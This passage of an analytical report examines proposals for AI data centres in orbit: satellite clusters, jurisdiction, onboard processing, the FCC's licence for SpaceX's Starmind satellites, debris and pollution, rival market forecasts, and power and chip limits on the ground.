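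Agüera y Arcas and colleagues therefore propose flying the satellites close together. Their example has 81 satellites within a radius of 1 km, at an average altitude of 650 km, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. Each link would use 24 colours of light carrying 400 gigabits a second each, or 9.6 terabits a second in total. At distances of about 300 metres, 16 smaller telescopes with separate beams could replace a single larger one, which would multiply the capacity again.

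The satellites could stay together without constantly firing their engines. Each would follow a slightly different orbit, but all the orbits would take the same time, so the satellites would return to the same arrangement after each trip round the Earth. The Earth's bulge would slowly distort this pattern. Google calculates that, with a small adjustment to the cluster's shape, correcting the distortion would require a total speed change of less than 3 metres per second a year for a satellite 1 km from the centre, which would use a modest amount of fuel.

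So far, Google has sent 800 gigabits a second in each direction across a short gap in a laboratory. In 2027, it plans to use two satellites to test whether laser links can support an AI job split between them, according to Google Research's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*.

A cluster of 81 satellites would also be small for training. At 100 kilowatts each, they would supply 8.1 megawatts. Training a leading model takes tens of megawatts, and the requirement is growing 2.2-fold a year, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*. A 50-megawatt job would need 500 satellites, which at the same spacing would form a cluster with a radius of about 2.5 km (author's calculations).

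Another way to get fast links is to put more chips on one spacecraft. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes running inference on a long satellite made of panels, with copper cables that carry 800 gigabits a second over half a metre.

### Whose law applies to a satellite

BCG expects some governments to pay extra for sovereign workloads, such as AI services that use health and tax records, or backup computing for critical systems. Whether a satellite can keep that work from coming under foreign control depends on who registers it, who operates it, where its data is sent on the ground and who launches it.

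Under Article VIII of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it in space. Passing over other countries does not give them jurisdiction over it. Article II bars states from claiming space as their territory, so a law that requires data to stay on national territory might rule out even a satellite that the country itself had registered.

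Only a launching state can register a satellite. The 1975 Registration Convention defines a launching state as one that launches the satellite or arranges its launch, or whose territory or facilities it is launched from. If a European government bought a satellite and hired SpaceX to launch it from Florida, that government and the United States would both be launching states and would have to agree on which one registered it. The European government could keep jurisdiction over the satellite by being the one to register it. It wouldn't have jurisdiction if it rented computing on SpaceX's own satellites, which the United States registers.

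American law would also apply to the operator. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid legal order can make a US company hand over data it controls, even if it stores the data abroad. Moving the data to orbit wouldn't change that. Encryption can limit what the company is able to hand over, and Johnston says Starcloud can run encrypted workloads without knowing what they contain. But the customer would still depend on a foreign company to keep the service running.

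Data from a satellite may pass through another country's network on its way to the ground. A government could avoid this by sending the data directly to a station on its own soil, but each satellite would be in view for only a few minutes at a time. Relaying the data through Starlink would be faster but would use an American network. A government that wanted both speed and independence would need its own relay satellites or a large fleet.

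Computing satellites need replacing about every five years. A country without its own large rocket would therefore need a foreign company, and in practice that company's government, to agree to launch each new generation.

A domestic data centre avoids most of these problems and costs less. In separate advice on AI sovereignty, BCG (2026) tells governments to ensure that sensitive workloads can run domestically. The United States and China are best placed to control every stage in orbit, but they also have plenty of territory for data centres.

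The case for orbit is stronger for backups that would survive a flood, an earthquake or an invasion, and for military work that already relies on satellites. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from a national security institute at the University of Virginia, lists physically separate computing for national security among the advantages. Buyers for these uses may well pay 1.5 times the price, but BCG doesn't estimate how much they would buy.

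### Data that satellites collect

Satellites that observe the Earth have a more direct reason to compute in orbit, because they often collect more data than they can send down. Less than a tenth of the useful data from traditional satellites reaches the ground, according to *活力中国调研行*, a report by the news site Zhejiang Online (Dai, 2026). A satellite that analyses its own pictures can discard the cloudy ones and send only the results.

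AI already does this kind of work on satellites. *AI Infrastructure in Space* lists cloud detection, checks on the satellite's condition, and planning. ESA's Φ-Sat-2 uses AI to process data on board, and NASA has put Spaceborne Computer-2 on the International Space Station, as Key4biz (2025) reported. Starcloud has analysed radar images on its H100, according to ISS Tracker's *Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites*.

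China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has the most varied published results. Zhejiang Lab, a non-profit research institute in Hangzhou, leads the project, which launched its first 12 satellites in May 2025 and had put 20 AI models into orbit by July 2026. Dai and Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *三体计算星座*, a report in China Youth Daily, describe these tests:

- **Fire.** On 12 November 2025, during routine imaging, a model spotted a fire in north-west China and marked its location and the extent of the smoke. It classified the fire as probably burning straw.
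- **Water.** On 6 February 2026, three satellites worked together to map water, and picked out the main bodies of water even though the surface was frozen.
- **Gamma-ray bursts.** Two satellites with X-ray detectors identified these brief flashes from deep space on board. The data sent down fell from hundreds of megabytes a day to tens of kilobytes, and processing time fell from hours to seconds.

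A weather satellite that joined the project on 24 July 2026 carries forecasting models. The project expects it to produce forecasts in minutes instead of hours and send down only the results.

These tests show that satellites can share a job and greatly reduce how much data they send to Earth. They are weaker evidence of accuracy. Dai reports that the gamma-ray model was 99% accurate, but doesn't say how many bursts it was tested on. All the results come from the project itself.

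They also need little computing. The 1,000 satellites planned by about 2032 would together perform 10¹⁸ operations a second. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so if the Chinese figure is for similar operations, the constellation would match about 500 H100s. Those would draw 350 kilowatts, about what three of SpaceX's AI1 satellites would supply (author's calculations). Wang Jian, who directs the lab, said there is no need to rush to decide what the constellation is for, because infrastructure is valuable mainly for the room it leaves for other people's ideas.

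### When computing in orbit beats sending data down

*When to compute in space* (Thummala and Falco, 2025) describes a formal method for choosing between a satellite's own computer, a data centre in orbit, a computer at a ground station and an ordinary data centre. It first rejects any site that is too slow, unreliable, inaccurate or expensive, or that the law rules out. It then scores each remaining site from 0 to 1 on measures such as delay, energy use, cost and the quality of its data link. A site's overall score is a weighted average of these scores, minus a penalty for missing information, and the method selects the site with the highest overall score.

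In the paper's first example, a satellite has to detect an intruder in its computer system within 250 milliseconds. Both sites on the ground are too slow. Before the penalty, the satellite's own computer leads the data centre in orbit by 0.806 to 0.801. After the penalty, the data centre leads by 0.745 to 0.742, practically a tie. The paper lists the same measurements for both, so the penalty should have been equal and the satellite's own computer should have won.

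The second example uses made-up figures to compare places to train an AI model. A data centre on Earth scores 0.784 and a cluster in orbit scores 0.675, even though the example assumes that a unit of training costs $10 in orbit and $12 on Earth. The method helps show which assumptions drive a decision, but it does not give a general break-even point.

On cost alone, processing in orbit is worthwhile when the extra cost of computing there is less than the cost of the transmission it saves. Weiss and colleagues estimate that detecting wildfires takes about 362 billion calculations per megabyte of images. On a GPU that sustains 300 trillion calculations a second, processing a gigabyte takes 1.2 seconds. At the 2026 prices that Nishball and colleagues calculate, $10.91 per GPU-hour in orbit and $2.49 on Earth, this costs 0.3 cents more per gigabyte in orbit. A radio link running at 1 gigabit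 a second carries 7.5 gigabytes a minute, so processing in orbit is cheaper if a minute of ground-station time costs more than about 2 cents (author's calculations). It almost certainly does, so today's premium hardly matters for this kind of work, as long as other jobs keep the chip busy the rest of the time.

The same small computing needs limit the market. Weiss and colleagues expect several tens of thousands of satellites in orbit by 2040 to 2050. In their more demanding Earth-observation example, each client satellite needs 905 billion calculations a second. About 150 GPUs, carried on three 100-kilowatt satellites, could serve 50,000 such clients. Future users may want far larger models and sharper images, but even 1,000 times as much computing would take 0.3 gigawatts, less than 2% of the 18 to 27 gigawatts that BCG's forecast requires in the starting case (author's calculations). Johnston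 expects other spacecraft to be Starcloud's main customers at first, and says they pay much higher prices than customers on Earth. For that 0.3 gigawatts to earn even a tenth of BCG's $240 billion, spacecraft customers would have to pay more than six times as much per gigawatt as the $12 billion to $13 billion a year earned on Earth.

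## Licences, debris and pollution

Operators also need a government's permission to fly. On 25 November 2026 the FCC permitted SpaceX to fly up to one million Starmind satellites, in a 14-page order, DA 26-1273 (Boucher, 2026, *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*). The FCC's Space Bureau issued the order without a vote by the commissioners, so opponents can still ask the full commission to review it.

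### What the order requires

SpaceX's satellites may fly in six altitude bands between 500 and 1,002 km. Riley (2026), in *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers*, reports that SpaceX would lose the licence if it missed any of four deadlines. A satellite counts towards a deadline only once it is working in its assigned orbit, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026).

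| Deadline (25 November) | Satellites working | Computing at 120 kW each | Satellites to add per year since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 1 | 0.12 MW | – |
| 2035 | 100,000 | 12 GW | 50,000 |
| 2038 | 500,000 | 60 GW | 133,000 |
| 2040 | 1,000,000 | 120 GW | 250,000 |

*(The last two columns are the author's calculations. SpaceX could spread the first 100,000 over more years by starting before 2033.)*

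It's unclear how firm the last deadline is. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) says the authorisation doesn't specify whether SpaceX must launch all one million. Riley also doesn't mention a bond, which satellite companies have traditionally forfeited to the FCC for missing their deadlines. The FCC's long-standing rules capped the bond at $5 million, which would hardly matter to a project of this size.

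The order imposes stricter conditions on debris. The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for the two bands below 600 km. The other four start at 686 km or higher, and SpaceX must file a final plan before putting satellites there. It must also report twice a year how many satellites are in orbit, how many have re-entered the atmosphere and how often it acted to avoid a close approach.

The licence covers only a backup radio link for tracking and commanding the satellites. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports that SpaceX must stop transmitting if it causes harmful interference and can't claim protection from other operators' signals. The licence lasts 15 years from the date SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works.

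### The objections

Amazon, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society each asked the FCC to deny the application. Amazon and Viasat both run satellite communications businesses, and Amazon's, Leo (formerly Kuiper), competes directly with Starlink. In its petition, Amazon called SpaceX's plan "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan". Objections in the case also covered radio interference, crowding, debris and environmental harm.

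The FCC rejected all three petitions. It responded to the complaint about scale that its rules set no limit on the number of satellites in a constellation. It told the astronomers that the satellites' infrared brightness was outside the scope of a radio licence. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the FCC also considers environmental effects to be outside its jurisdiction.

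The FCC therefore carried out no environmental review, which Common Dreams' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* (2026) lists among the critics' main complaints. SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026) reported on 1 October that the agency had already voted to exempt satellite licensing from reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act. The astronomers replied that no other licensing agency can take their concerns into account. The FAA reviews launch sites, but not the effects of a million satellites in orbit or when they burn up.

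### What a licence says about the fleet

The FCC didn't judge whether computing in orbit would work or make money. Its deadlines also look like a standard timetable rather than an assessment of what SpaceX's factories can produce, because they match the rules of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies. Those rules give an operator seven years to bring its first satellite into use. It then has two years from the end of that period to deploy 10% of the constellation, five to deploy half and seven to finish it.

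SpaceX has warned investors that its orbital computing plans are unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to Via Satellite's *Daily News Feed* (2026). Adam Becker, an astrophysicist, called the million satellites "a fantasy" in Grantham-Philips (2026), *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers*. For Starlink, SpaceX originally sought 42,000 satellites and has about 11,000 in orbit, a little over a quarter of its request but still far more than anyone else has built.

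The licence could conflict with BCG's forecast. In the starting case, the forecast requires 185,000 to 267,000 satellites in 2040. Even if SpaceX flew all of them, it would fall at least 233,000 satellites short of the licence's 2038 deadline (author's calculation) and would need the FCC to relax the deadlines. The order removes one legal obstacle to the forecast, but it is very weak evidence that the fleet will be built.

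### The other applicants

Smith cites a list of nine companies planning data centres in orbit, compiled by the Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space. Five are American and need FCC approval. The FCC has approved only SpaceX's application so far.

Blue Origin's licence application for 51,600 satellites and Starcloud's for 88,000 are still pending. At 100 kilowatts per satellite, the two fleets would supply 14 gigawatts, less than the 18 to 27 gigawatts that BCG's forecast requires (author's calculation). Without SpaceX, the forecast would therefore depend on larger satellites or on capacity from China.

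Chinese operators need the FCC's permission only to serve American customers. Besides the state-coordinated plan for about 200,000 satellites, the company Adaspace is building a constellation of 2,800, according to a report cited in *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (Marcy, 2026). No international body decides how many satellites each country may launch. The International Telecommunication Union coordinates satellite frequencies, but it doesn't allocate room in low Earth orbit.

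### Room in the dawn-dusk orbit

Most of these companies want the dawn-dusk orbit, a thin ring around the Earth that is about 43,500 km long at an altitude of 550 km. If an operator stacked 100 such rings 1 km apart, between altitudes of 500 and 600 km, the satellites in BCG's fleet would be 16 to 24 km apart within each ring, or two to three seconds of flight (author's calculation).

Starmind satellites would be 70 to 75 metres across, according to Szondy, so they would physically fit. Satellites in the same ring also travel in the same direction at nearly the same speed. A satellite 1 km below its neighbour overtakes it at only about 1.6 metres a second (author's calculation).

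The danger comes from satellites that don't share this motion. Satellites can travel north over either the dusk side or the dawn side of the Earth, and both routes get nearly constant sunlight. But satellites on different routes meet almost head-on above the equator, at about 15 km a second (author's calculation). Competing operators would have to agree on a direction or keep to different altitudes. They would also have to share the region with existing satellites. Boucher points out that the first Starmind satellites would fly just below Canadian ones.

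Published estimates of how many satellites low Earth orbit can hold are a poor guide here. Researchers often treat satellites like gas molecules, moving in random directions and spread evenly across each altitude layer. That exaggerates the collision risk within an orderly ring and misses the crowding from putting most of the fleet in one narrow region. The estimates also depend heavily on how many satellites fail and how reliably operators remove them.

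Orbit probably has enough room for the fleet that BCG's forecast requires, but satellite failures or a lack of coordination between rival operators could limit the fleet to a smaller size.

### Collisions and dead satellites

A collision can create thousands of fragments, which may hit other satellites and create more. Engineers call a self-sustaining chain of such collisions the Kessler syndrome. Marcy cites an ESA estimate of more than a million pieces of debris between 1 and 10 cm across in low Earth orbit, most of them too small to track. Debris from other orbits can hit a dawn-dusk satellite at about 10 km a second. At that speed, a 1 kg piece carries 50 million joules, about as much energy as 12 kg of TNT (author's conversion).

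Many smaller hits do little harm. Marcy notes that NASA has recorded more than 1,400 impacts on the International Space Station, and most left only pits or surface damage.

Starlink's record is the best evidence that a company can manage a large fleet. In January 2026 the FCC approved 7,500 more satellites after it "evaluated the real-world performance" of those already launched, according to ISS Tracker's *FCC approves 7,500 additional Starlink satellites*. By the end of 2025, no working Starlink satellite was known to have collided with another spacecraft. But avoiding collisions takes constant effort. SpaceX told the FCC that its roughly 7,500 satellites made about 144,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025.

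At the same rate per satellite, BCG's fleet would make 7 to 10 million manoeuvres a year, or one every three to four seconds (author's calculation). SpaceX's software already decides automatically when to move a satellite, and it does so at much lower risk than most operators do, which inflates the count. But the rate could rise as the orbit fills. Operators also need to know where other satellites are, and rules the FCC adopted in July 2026 require them to share such data.

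Satellites that can no longer steer are a bigger problem. Even if only 2% of BCG's fleet failed each year, the rate implied by its 1.5x cost premium, operators would lose 3,700 to 5,300 satellites (author's calculation). Some could still steer themselves down, but the rest would drift through the paths of working satellites.

Altitude largely determines how long a dead satellite remains a danger. Below 600 km, the thin upper atmosphere usually drags it down within a few years. At 1,000 km, an ordinary satellite can stay up for centuries. A computing satellite would fall faster, because its panels are large for its weight, but could still stay up for decades. In January 2026, the FCC deferred a decision on 14,988 proposed Starlink satellites, mainly those intended for orbits above 600 km (SatNews, 2026).

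The FCC normally requires satellites in this region to re-enter within five years of finishing their work. SpaceX asked to move some of the higher ones into disposal orbits around the Earth or the Sun instead, but the FCC deferred the request because it had too little information. Reaching an orbit around the Sun would take a lot of fuel. With a low-thrust engine, a satellite at 1,000 km would have to change its speed by about 7.4 km a second to escape the Earth, nearly 20 times the change needed to spiral down to 300 km (author's calculation).

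### Metals from burning satellites

Re-entry removes a satellite from orbit but leaves metal in the atmosphere. For *Metals from spacecraft reentry in stratospheric aerosol particles*, Murphy, Abou-Ghanem and colleagues (2023) sampled the stratosphere from a research aircraft. About 10% of the larger sulphuric acid particles they found contained aluminium and other metals from spacecraft. They expected planned satellites to raise that share to as much as half, with unknown effects.

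Aluminium is the main concern because it forms aluminium oxide, which can help chlorine destroy ozone. *Potential Ozone Depletion From Satellite Demise During Atmospheric Reentry* (Ferreira, Huang and colleagues, 2024) estimates from a simulation that a 250 kg satellite produces about 30 kg of aluminium oxide particles on reentry. It puts the total for 2022 at about 17 tonnes and projects more than 360 tonnes a year from the large constellations planned at the time.

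In the starting case, 74,000 to 107,000 tonnes of satellites from BCG's fleet would burn up each year. At the same ratio, they would release 8,900 to 12,800 tonnes of aluminium oxide, about 25 to 36 times the 360 tonnes. Satellites twice as heavy would double that (author's calculations). The ratio may not hold for computing satellites, which would carry more silicon and perhaps more carbon fibre.

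In *Investigating the Potential Atmospheric Accumulation and Radiative Impact...* (2025), a study of satellite re-entry, Maloney, Portmann and colleagues modelled almost exactly this amount, 10,000 tonnes a year. In the model, parts of the upper atmosphere warmed by up to 1.5°C and winds around the poles changed. These results depend on the size of the particles, which nobody has measured well. They give reason to expect a noticeable effect at the scale of BCG's forecast, but they are not a reliable estimate of the harm.

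### Rocket exhaust

Rockets also release soot and gases directly into the stratosphere, where soot can stay for years because no rain washes it out. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* (Revell, Bannister and colleagues, 2025) modelled 2,040 launches a year. In the model, average ozone fell by 0.29%, and springtime ozone over Antarctica fell by 3.9%.

The starting case needs only 490 to 710 launches a year, but Starship burns about ten times as much propellant as a Falcon 9. However, much of the ozone loss in the model came from chlorine, which solid-fuel rockets emit and Starship doesn't. Starship's methane fuel should also produce less soot than Falcon 9's kerosene. The main uncertainty is how much less, because researchers have few measurements of methane engines at high altitude.

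### Water and carbon saved on Earth

Despite this pollution, orbital data centres could save water and reduce emissions on the ground. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023 while using 176 terawatt-hours of electricity. At that rate, data centres drawing 18 to 27 gigawatts on Earth would consume 59 to 89 billion litres a year (author's calculation). Newer sites that recirculate their cooling water would use much less.

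The possible carbon saving is large too. A gigawatt of compute running constantly on average American grid power causes about 3.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, or 16 million over five years. A Starship launch burns roughly 1,100 tonnes of methane, which produces about 3,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The 133 launches for a gigawatt of BCG's satellites would emit 0.4 million tonnes, 2.5% of the five-year grid total (author's calculations). This excludes soot, fuel production and satellite manufacturing.

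*Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit* (Ohs, Stock and colleagues, 2025) found instead that computing in orbit could cause up to ten times the emissions of computing on Earth, mainly because of launch and re-entry. The comparison depends heavily on how much satellite hardware each kilowatt of computing needs, which rocket carries it and how clean the power on Earth is. Moving to orbit would save little carbon compared with a data centre on the ground that ran on solar or nuclear power.

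These savings also exist only if satellites replace data centres that companies would otherwise build. BCG expects orbital data centres to complement those on the ground, so some of the computing in orbit may add to computing on the ground rather than replace it.

### The night sky

Marcy calculated how an orbiting data centre much larger than Starmind would look from the ground. A 5-gigawatt structure with solar arrays 4 km by 4 km would appear nearly as wide as the Moon. It would shine at magnitude −5.5 to −7, brighter than Venus. (Lower magnitudes are brighter, and a difference of five means a 100-fold difference in brightness.) People would see it for about 90 minutes after sunset and before sunrise, and even in daylight near those times.

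The estimate scales up the brightness of today's Starlink satellites by panel area, so it holds only if engineers could dim a structure 4 km wide as well as they dim those satellites. Marcy also overstates how long such a structure would hide a star, giving minutes in the abstract and seconds in the text. An object 4 km long moving at 7.6 km a second would pass in front of a star in about half a second (author's calculation).

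Starlink satellites with 105 square metres of panel appear at magnitude 6 to 7.5, just too faint to see without a telescope. By Marcy's method, a 100-kilowatt satellite with a 510-square-metre array would be about five times as bright, at magnitude 4.3 to 5.8, and visible to the naked eye from a dark site (author's calculation).

If BCG's whole fleet flew in the dawn-dusk ring at 600 km, about 13% of it would be above the horizon at once in places where the ring passes overhead. That is 25,000 to 35,000 satellites in the sky around sunset and sunrise (author's calculation), compared with about 4,500 stars visible to the naked eye. Most of the satellites would be low in the sky and too faint to see, but telescopes would still detect them.

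For much of the world, the ring of satellites would sink below the horizon after sunset, leaving the middle of the night clearer. Near the equator, satellites at 600 km would set about an hour and a half after sunset, and those at 1,000 km about two hours after (author's calculation). At high latitudes in summer, they could stay visible all night. The American Astronomical Society objects that large satellites in the higher bands would remain bright for longer, and that heat from their radiators could interfere with infrared telescopes. Dark coatings could reduce the reflected sunlight but not the heat.

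## Other forecasts, and whether a shortage on Earth would raise the share

Forecasts of computing in orbit range from about 2 gigawatts in 2040 to a few hundred gigawatts launched every year from 2031. BCG's forecast falls between the two, at 10% to 15% of the market, or 18 to 27 gigawatts at today's revenue per gigawatt.

### What other forecasters expect

Musk's forecast is the highest. In a February 2026 interview quoted by Nishball and colleagues, he predicted that in five years SpaceX would launch more AI computing each year than the total running on Earth. In July he said SpaceX would have a large deployment by 2028 (Giella, 2026, *Data centers in space*). The company has agreed to give him up to 302 million shares if it builds data centres off Earth on a vast scale. Nishball and colleagues valued those shares at $30 billion to $60 billion before the company's stock market listing.

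Market research firms expect far less. MarketsandMarkets' *Space-based Data Center Market worth $28.16 billion by 2040* (2026) puts the market at $0.11 billion in 2026, so it would have to grow by about 49% a year to reach the 2040 forecast. That forecast is about a tenth of BCG's. If the $28 billion is revenue from computing, it corresponds to 2.2 to 2.3 gigawatts (author's calculations). If it includes sales of satellites and equipment, the two forecasts aren't directly comparable.

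Two forecasts for 2035 nearly agree. ABI Research's *Data Centers in Space* (2026) forecasts up to 18,600 data centres in orbit with 1.5 gigawatts of computing, or about 81 kilowatts each. *Beyond Earth* (2025), a paper that urges governments to buy computing in orbit, forecasts $3.8 billion in its base case and more than $20 billion if launch costs fall below $200 per kilogram and the largest cloud companies enter the market. The higher figure corresponds to at least 1.5 to 1.7 gigawatts. Capacity in orbit would have to grow by 64% to 78% a year to get from 1.5 gigawatts in 2035 to BCG's 18 to 27 gigawatts in 2040 (author's calculations), which is faster than Falcon 9 launches grew between 2020 and 2025.

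Analysys Mason forecasts 379 petabytes of data traffic by 2035, but traffic is a poor measure of computing. If the figure is annual, it would equal the output of about 11,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each if they produced text, but only about 230 if they produced high-definition video (author's calculation).

Forethought expects little computing in orbit before 2030 but thinks space could house "much or even the majority" of new capacity during the 2030s. In its slow scenario, SpaceX launches about 4 gigawatts in 2031. In its fast scenario, up to 100 gigawatts are running by the end of 2030, after more than 10,000 Starship launches in 2028 alone. SpaceX has launched Starship only four times this year, so the fast scenario is very unlikely.

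*Data Centers in Space* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which advises Congress, says only that developers plan to deploy "some data center satellites" by the mid-2030s. Karen Howard, a GAO official, gave Giella a stronger estimate, saying that facilities able to replace large ones on the ground would arrive in the mid-2030s. The forecast of large facilities is sometimes credited to GAO itself. Neither Howard nor *Data Centers in Space* gives a market share.

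Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, is more doubtful. He called it "highly unlikely" that data centres in orbit would be practical or economic in the next decade or two. BCG's partner, Novaspace, is cautious too. Its white paper *Space Data Centers* (Filotico, Puteaux and colleagues, 2026) says that matching costs on Earth will most likely take "years if not decades".

| Forecaster | What the forecast measures | Main condition | Interest |
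|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | A few hundred gigawatts launched a year by 2031 | Power and sites on Earth run short | Runs SpaceX and could earn shares |
| Nishball and colleagues, "Elon Musk" scenario | High hundreds of gigawatts added a year | Building on Earth slows after 2028 while chip output grows | Their firm sells the model |
| Forethought | Possibly most new capacity in the 2030s | Starship becomes cheap and reusable | No obvious commercial interest |
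| BCG | 10% to 15% of market revenue in 2040 | Enough suitable work moves to orbit | Advises space companies and governments |
| MarketsandMarkets | $28 billion market in 2040 | Not given | Sells market reports |
| ABI Research | 1.5 gigawatts in 2035 | Launch and satellite costs fall | Sells market reports |
| Howard, GAO | Large facilities in the mid-2030s | Engineers solve power, cooling and data transfer | Public official |
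| Garman, Amazon | Not practical for 10 to 20 years | Launches stay rare and expensive | Sells computing on the ground |

An estimate by the Innovation for Cool Earth Forum, a climate conference, supports the launch figures behind BCG's forecast. According to Giella, the forum calculated that keeping 10% of 2030's expected AI computing in orbit would take at least 700 launches a year of a Starship-sized rocket. In the starting case, BCG's fleet needs 490 to 710.

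### Suitable work or a shortage of sites

The forecasts differ mainly because they assume different reasons for computing in orbit. BCG looks for work that suits satellites and assumes that some customers will pay more to run it there. Musk argues that power, turbines and permits on Earth will run short, so companies will have nowhere else to put their chips. If he is right, the extra cost would hardly matter, and almost any inference could move to orbit.

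Nishball and colleagues model the future with and without a shortage on Earth. In their base case, Earth still has plenty of room when the costs of computing in orbit and on the ground converge around 2040, so going to orbit is optional. In their "Elon Musk" scenario, yearly additions of capacity on Earth peak in 2028 and stay low for decades. Both cases assume much stronger growth in chip production than the firm's ordinary industry forecasts, which count only confirmed plans.

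Bain & Company also thinks a lasting slowdown in data centre construction on Earth would be the strongest sign of demand for orbital data centres. It expects these to begin scaling up in the early 2030s.

### How much more Earth can supply

Nishball and colleagues test Musk's argument by comparing power for data centres with oil. In the 1970s many people expected oil production to reach a geological limit, but higher prices made it worth drilling in harder places, and supply grew. Nishball and colleagues divide the power available to data centres into four layers, which companies would turn to roughly in order as the cheaper ones filled up.

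The table adds an estimate of how each layer affects the cost of computing. The estimate starts from their 2026 figure of $2.49 per GPU-hour on Earth and changes only the cost of the site and its power equipment, which is about $12.7 million per megawatt in their example.

| Source of power | Cost per megawatt | How much it could supply | Resulting cost of a GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | $12–15 million | Enough to keep up with chips until about 2027 | $2.47–2.56 |
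| Converted sites, mainly bitcoin mines | $10–15 million | 8–10 gigawatts in the near term | $2.41–2.56 |
| On-site generation | $15–20 million | Tens of gigawatts a year by 2027 | $2.56–2.71 |
| New factories for power equipment | Over $20 million | Depends on investment | Over $2.71 |

*(The last column is the author's calculation.)*

The American grid's spare capacity, after allowing for peak demand and a safety reserve, fell from 70 gigawatts in 2021 to 18 in 2025. Nishball and colleagues expect a shortfall of about 40 gigawatts by 2030. Companies are responding by generating their own power, mostly from gas. On-site generation supplied less than 7% of new AI data centre capacity in 2025, and Nishball and colleagues expect it to supply half by 2028.

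Texas has authorised 7.65 gigawatts of gas generation on a single ranch, according to the developer's account in the University of Houston Law Center's *What happens when an emerging industry decides to secede*. That is between 28% and 43% of the power that the whole orbital fleet in BCG's forecast would supply (author's calculation). The permit doesn't guarantee that anyone will build the plant.

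On-site power costs $110 to $170 per megawatt-hour. Even at the top of that range, and with a site costing $20 million per megawatt, a GPU-hour on Earth would cost about $2.89, 16% more than now. A GPU-hour in orbit would cost $3.74 at BCG's premium of 1.5x. Construction costs alone would raise the cost on Earth to that level only if the site and its equipment cost about $54 million per megawatt, more than four times the present figure (author's calculations).

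The fourth layer has no clear upper price. Only a few companies make the special steel used in large transformers, copper is hard to mine quickly, and building hundreds of gigawatts would take many skilled workers. But $54 million is far above $20 million, and high prices would give manufacturers a strong reason to expand.

### The chip shortage comes first

Power wasn't the main limit in mid-2026. Nishball and colleagues reported in June that data centres had room and power for more AI chips than were available. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, was short of capacity on its 3-nanometre process. AI was set to take just under 60% of that capacity in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Memory was also short. AI's share of the production of DRAM, the standard working memory, was set to rise from 12% in 2023 to about 70% in 2027.

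Putting data centers in orbit can't relieve a chip shortage, because satellites need the same chips as data centers on Earth. It may make the shortage worse, because the spare chips that operators send up to cover failures could have been earning money on the ground.

Chip production also limits how much computing could go into space. According to Nishball and colleagues, a gigawatt of computing takes 354,000 wafers, including those for memory chips. Wafers are the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. Launching 300 gigawatts a year, as Musk's forecast implies, would take about 106 million wafers a year, roughly six times TSMC's annual output. BCG's fleet would need 3.6 to 5.4 gigawatts of new chips a year to replace old satellites, or 1.3 to 1.9 million wafers (author's calculations).

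Musk plans to supply chips from Terafab, a factory he announced in March 2026 that would send 80% of its output to orbit. It would start at 100,000 wafers a month and eventually reach a million. That could supply orbit with 2.7 gigawatts a year at first and 27 gigawatts a year at full size (author's calculation). The initial supply would cover half to three-quarters of what BCG's fleet needs. The full-size factory would still supply less than a tenth of 300 gigawatts, and Nishball and colleagues point out that no company except TSMC has added that much capacity in a decade.

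They expect new chip factories to ease the shortage somewhat between 2032 and 2034. After that, power and sites could become the main limit again, just as operators would be launching the satellites that BCG expects to be working in 2040. The chip shortage is therefore a much bigger problem for forecasts for 2030 than for BCG's forecast for 2040.

### Queues, bans and pauses in 2026

Waits for a grid connection are long in the busiest markets. Nishball and colleagues put the wait in northern Virginia at about seven years. *Data centers in space* (2026), by JLL, a property firm that works with data centre owners, gives waits of two years in Mumbai to as many as ten in Amsterdam and Tokyo.

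Local opposition to data centres grew quickly this year. Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, reported that American communities had passed more than 300 bans or temporary pauses between 2023 and the end of June 2026, most of them in 2026. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). CalMatters' *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026) counted at least 26 measures passed or proposed in California between June and October. In September, Loudoun County in Virginia, the core of the world's largest data centre market, voted to pause new applications.

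On 14 July New York became the first state to impose a statewide pause on new data centres. It covers those that need more than 50 megawatts. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports that 14 state legislatures have considered restrictions. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month pause, but the governor vetoed it.

Texas matters more because of its size. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centre projects waiting to connect to the state's grid and stopped approvals until the audit was finished. Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that companies had requested 474 gigawatts of new power, about 90% of it for data centres. That is more than four times the capacity of all the data centres in the world today (author's calculation, using JLL's figure of about 100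 gigawatts). Many of the requests must therefore be speculative.

The pause also had limits. Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* that the audit covers up to 300 projects, and TechSpot says that projects with their own power were exempt. Rains (2026) reported in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* that the state's environmental regulators were reviewing data centre permits again by 18 November.

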